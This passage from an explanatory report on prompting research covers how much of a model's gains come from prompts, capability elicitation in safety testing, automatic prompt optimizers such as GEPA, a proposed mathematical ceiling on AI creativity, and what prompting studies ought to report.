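| Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the better model produced 0.0084 of the total gain of 0.0164, or 51%. Jahani and colleagues attribute the other half to users adapting their prompts. People who worked with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer and reused more of their earlier wording, even though nobody told them which model they had. The gain from adapting was about as large for weak participants as for strong ones.

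The even split depends on whether the model or the prompts change first. If the prompts change first, they add only 0.0020 on DALL-E 2, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the better model then adds 0.0144. Averaging the two orders, as Shapley values do, attributes about 30% of the gain to the prompts and about 70% to the model. Much of the benefit appears only when the better model and the better prompts are used together.

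The whole gain is also small, at about 0.19 standard deviations, and the adaptation effect only just passes the usual test of significance (p = 0.024). Above all, the task was to copy a picture, which is nearly the opposite of being original. The experiment shows that prompting can account for a measurable share of a model's improvement, but not how large that share would be for stories or ideas.

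### Why evaluators care

Governments and companies test what models can do, including whether they could help someone cause serious harm. A weak prompt makes a model look less able than it is, which is a dangerous mistake in these tests. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's abilities capability elicitation. It includes writing better prompts, giving the model tools, and keeping the best of several answers.

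The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls this work "part science, part craft" and says that current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. This figure covers tools and other aids as well as prompts, and it measures success at tasks, so it doesn't show how much prompts can raise originality.

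*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" unless it comes with a description of how the testers elicited those abilities. Holtzman and Tan would say the same of any score, but *Frontier Lag* draws the practical conclusion that readers need enough detail to judge how far a result falls short of what the model could have done.

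Testing every model with the same prompt can favour the model that the prompt happens to suit. Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, point out that standard test software uses a single prompt in this way, while companies that build products usually tune the prompt for each model. They argue that rankings from untuned prompts can therefore mislead, and Grok 4.1's changing rank in the plastic-bottle experiment supports their argument.

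The fullest guidance on how much effort testers should spend on prompts comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It builds on a draft that the US standards agency, NIST, announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network advises testers to score every model's answers in the same way, but to decide whether the prompts must also be the same based on the purpose of the test. Testers should use prompts like the ones customers will write if they want to know how a model performs in a customer service product, and tune the prompt for the model if they want to know the most it can do.

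For dangerous abilities, the relevant effort is how hard people who might misuse the model would try to elicit them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that the resources spent on elicitation should match those available to such people. The paper scores this part of the policy 75% and recommends that the developer state what those resources are.

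The same rule would work for creativity. A test of what a casual user gets from a chatbot needs one plain request, while a test of what a publisher could get might justify a week of tuning. Each test is fair for its purpose if the researcher says which it is.

Trying too hard is also a problem, because a tester can tune the prompt to quirks of the test questions. The network calls tuning on the same items that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it recommends using a few items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 30 everyday objects, that would mean 3 for exploration, 21 for tuning and 6 for the final test. Six objects are too few to compare small effects, but new objects are easy to add, so a creativity researcher could tune on 20 and test on 50.

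### Findings that expire

Prompting research may become outdated quickly, since a prompt that works on one model can fail on the next. Software engineering researchers raised this worry in a survey reported in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), and one called the overfitting of prompts to particular models "a big issue."

Holtzman and Tan reply that the important methods have lasted. Step-by-step reasoning and examples in the prompt work across many families of large models. They add that testing a prompt on several models helps separate what is true of language models generally from the quirks of one.

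The creativity experiments support both sides. In the 2026 retest of the GPT-4 prompts, the complaints still raised the creativity score, but the definition and hints no longer did. In the image experiment, old prompts still did better on the new model, but they achieved only about half of the available gain. Step-by-step reasoning, Holtzman and Tan's most durable finding, did not increase originality in the plastic bottle test.

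The objection is largely right about particular wordings but weaker against explanations. The claim that a model gives more varied answers when it lists several at once doesn't depend on exact wording, and anyone can test it again on next year's model. A study that only ranks wordings on one model will probably be out of date within a year or so, and Holtzman and Tan list prompts that survive model updates as an open problem.

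### Automatic prompt writers

Perhaps people needn't study prompts at all, because software can write them. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, is a more elaborate relative of OPRO, the method behind the prompts that readers ranked last. It starts from a simple prompt and repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few training tasks. It records the model's reasoning, answers and scores, along with any written feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed.
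2. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt scores higher on those tasks, it joins the pool, and the program scores it on a separate set of tasks.
4. The program chooses the next prompt to improve from those that are the best on at least one task. A prompt that handles one unusual case well can therefore survive even if its average is mediocre.

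On six tasks, including maths problems and questions that require several searches, GEPA beat a standard form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average and up to 20%, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters and usually learns from only a score, while GEPA changes only the prompt and learns from written explanations of failure. GEPA also beat MIPROv2, the leading prompt optimizer at the time, by more than 10%.

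The objection is mostly right for tasks like these, and there is little point in trying hundreds of wordings by hand. But GEPA needs training tasks and a reliable score. Maths answers can be marked right or wrong, but the available scores for originality favour long answers or don't match readers' judgments, and a better optimizer would only exploit those faults more efficiently. GEPA can also learn from human graders' written comments, so somebody could run it on readers' comments about stories, though this would be slow and expensive.

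Automatic rewriting can also miss what the user wants. When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts in the image experiment, it removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often by adding details that were not in the target picture. This is only weak evidence against optimizers like GEPA, because GPT-4 rewrote each prompt without seeing the target or any score.

GEPA may help prompt science more than it replaces it, because its prompts are readable. In one task, the model had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first search's results. The starting prompt was a single line. The final prompt included the rule that the first search often covers only part of the question, so the next query should target what is missing. For example, if the question is about a region and the first search returns the population of a small parish, the next query should name the region. A researcher can test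 whether that rule causes the performance gain and try it on another model.

### Effort spent on training

If training makes models repetitive, research on training might do more good than research on prompting. Shahhosseini and colleagues support part of this argument in their survey of scientific idea generation. They report that in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a description of a creative answer raised originality from 3.78 to 4.05 out of 5, and the scientist role raised it to 4.23. But they conclude that prompts mostly redistribute a model's answers within what it already knows, and that alignment training keeps those answers within safe territory even when the prompt asks the model to be "radically original".

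They illustrate this with a request for a completely new way of programming. The aligned model blends existing styles, while a less aligned one describes programs that evolve like nerve tissue. They made up both replies, so the example explains their view but is not evidence for it. The evidence is the literary experiment in which fine-tuning reversed trained writers' preference for human prose.

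Training can probably raise a model's limits further than prompting can. But most users can't retrain the models they use, and even a retrained model needs a prompt. Prompting also feeds into training. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, developers prompt a model to criticise its own answers against written principles and revise them, then train it on the revisions. Prompting fed into the development of reasoning models in a similar way. Shahhosseini and colleagues themselves recommend searching through many answers and having several models interact, neither of which changes the training.

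### A mathematical ceiling

David Cropley, a creativity researcher at the University of South Australia, argues in *The Cat Sat on the xxx?* that the way language models generate text limits their creativity, whatever the prompt. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Machines Can't Match Our Wildest Ideas*, he puts the limit at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which he places at the boundary between everyday ("little-c") and professional ("Pro-c") creativity.

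The number is easy to reproduce with a simple model of the argument. Suppose that the next word's effectiveness is the probability $p$ that the model gives it, that its novelty is $1-p$, and that creativity is the product of the two:

$$C = p\,(1-p).$$

A more likely word is more effective but less novel, and the product of effectiveness and novelty is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.25. In the University of South Australia (2025) release about the paper, Cropley says expert-level creativity would need a new architecture "capable of generating ideas not tied to past statistical patterns."

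The calculation's ceiling of 0.25 depends on how one combines the two parts. Kim and Runco's equal-weight formula takes the square root of the product, which raises the ceiling to 0.5. Showing that 0.25 marks the edge of professional work would also require scoring professionals on the same scale.

A bigger problem is that probability is a poor measure of effectiveness. A model can give a common misconception a high probability and a clever, correct solution a low one. Suppose a plain prompt gives "grind it into red pigment" a probability of 0.02 as a use for a brick, and a better prompt raises that to 0.5. If we treat the whole phrase as one choice, its score rises from about 0.02 to 0.25, because the formula measures how the model arrived at the answer. People judge the answer itself, and the same words surprise them just as much whichever prompt produced them.

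The formula would also limit people. A language model can assign a probability $p$ to every word of a novel by a human author, and $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 0.25. So either human writers have the same ceiling or the formula leaves out something important about creative writing, such as how the words work together. In the literary experiment, GPT-4o produced its text one token at a time both before and after fine-tuning, but trained writers' opinion of it reversed. This doesn't refute Cropley, because the writers judged imitation and quality, not originality, but it shows that the method of generation doesn't determine how good readers find the result.

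Wong and colleagues take Cropley's argument to mean that prompts work within a limited space. Even if that is true, a prompt still affects where in that space an answer falls, and most users are probably well below any ceiling.

### What a prompting study should report

Several groups have proposed reporting rules that agree on the basics. In the software engineering survey, 88% of respondents wanted papers to describe their prompts, and 69% considered the full text essential. Most considered an account of how the researchers tested and revised the prompts useful but not essential. For creativity studies, this history is at least as important as the text, because readers can't judge how much of the best prompt's result was luck without knowing how many prompts the researchers tried.

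*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) accepts that nobody can list every prompt they tried, but recommends that researchers explain how they arrived at the final one, what they changed and what effect the changes had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on dangerous capabilities, requires at least a list of elicitation methods. It gives full credit only if the report describes how the prompts were designed, with examples if possible.

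Another checklist, GUIDE-LLM, covers studies in behavioural science and is reproduced in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Researchers fill in separate entries when models play different parts in a study. Many creativity experiments would need two entries, because one model writes the answers and another rates them.

Together with the problems in the creativity experiments, these rules suggest the following list.

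| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, including standing instructions, follow-ups and the judge's prompt | A judge's criteria may also appear in the prompt under test |
| How many prompts the researchers tried, what they changed and why | The best of many scores is partly luck |
| Which items they used for tuning and which for the final test | A prompt may suit only the items that shaped it |
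| Model version, provider, date, temperature and reasoning effort | Two providers can serve the same model with different abilities |
| Number of runs per prompt and the spread of scores | One run can't separate the prompt from sampling variation |
| Originality, usefulness, number of ideas and length, each on its own | A gain in one often comes with a loss in another |
| How well an automatic judge agrees with people on the same kind of answer | Otherwise a prompt may please only the judge |
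| Results for a plain prompt and for a neutral one of similar length | Extra text or another attempt may explain the gain |

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness* acknowledges that its rules can't prevent prompt hacking, since a researcher can omit failed prompts from the report. Registering the prompts and the analysis before collecting any answers would make that harder. Jahani and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, but most of the creativity studies don't mention doing so.

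Publishing full prompts also lets others check a result years later. Goes and colleagues published the wording of their complaint prompts, and Moon and colleagues later used it to check the result.
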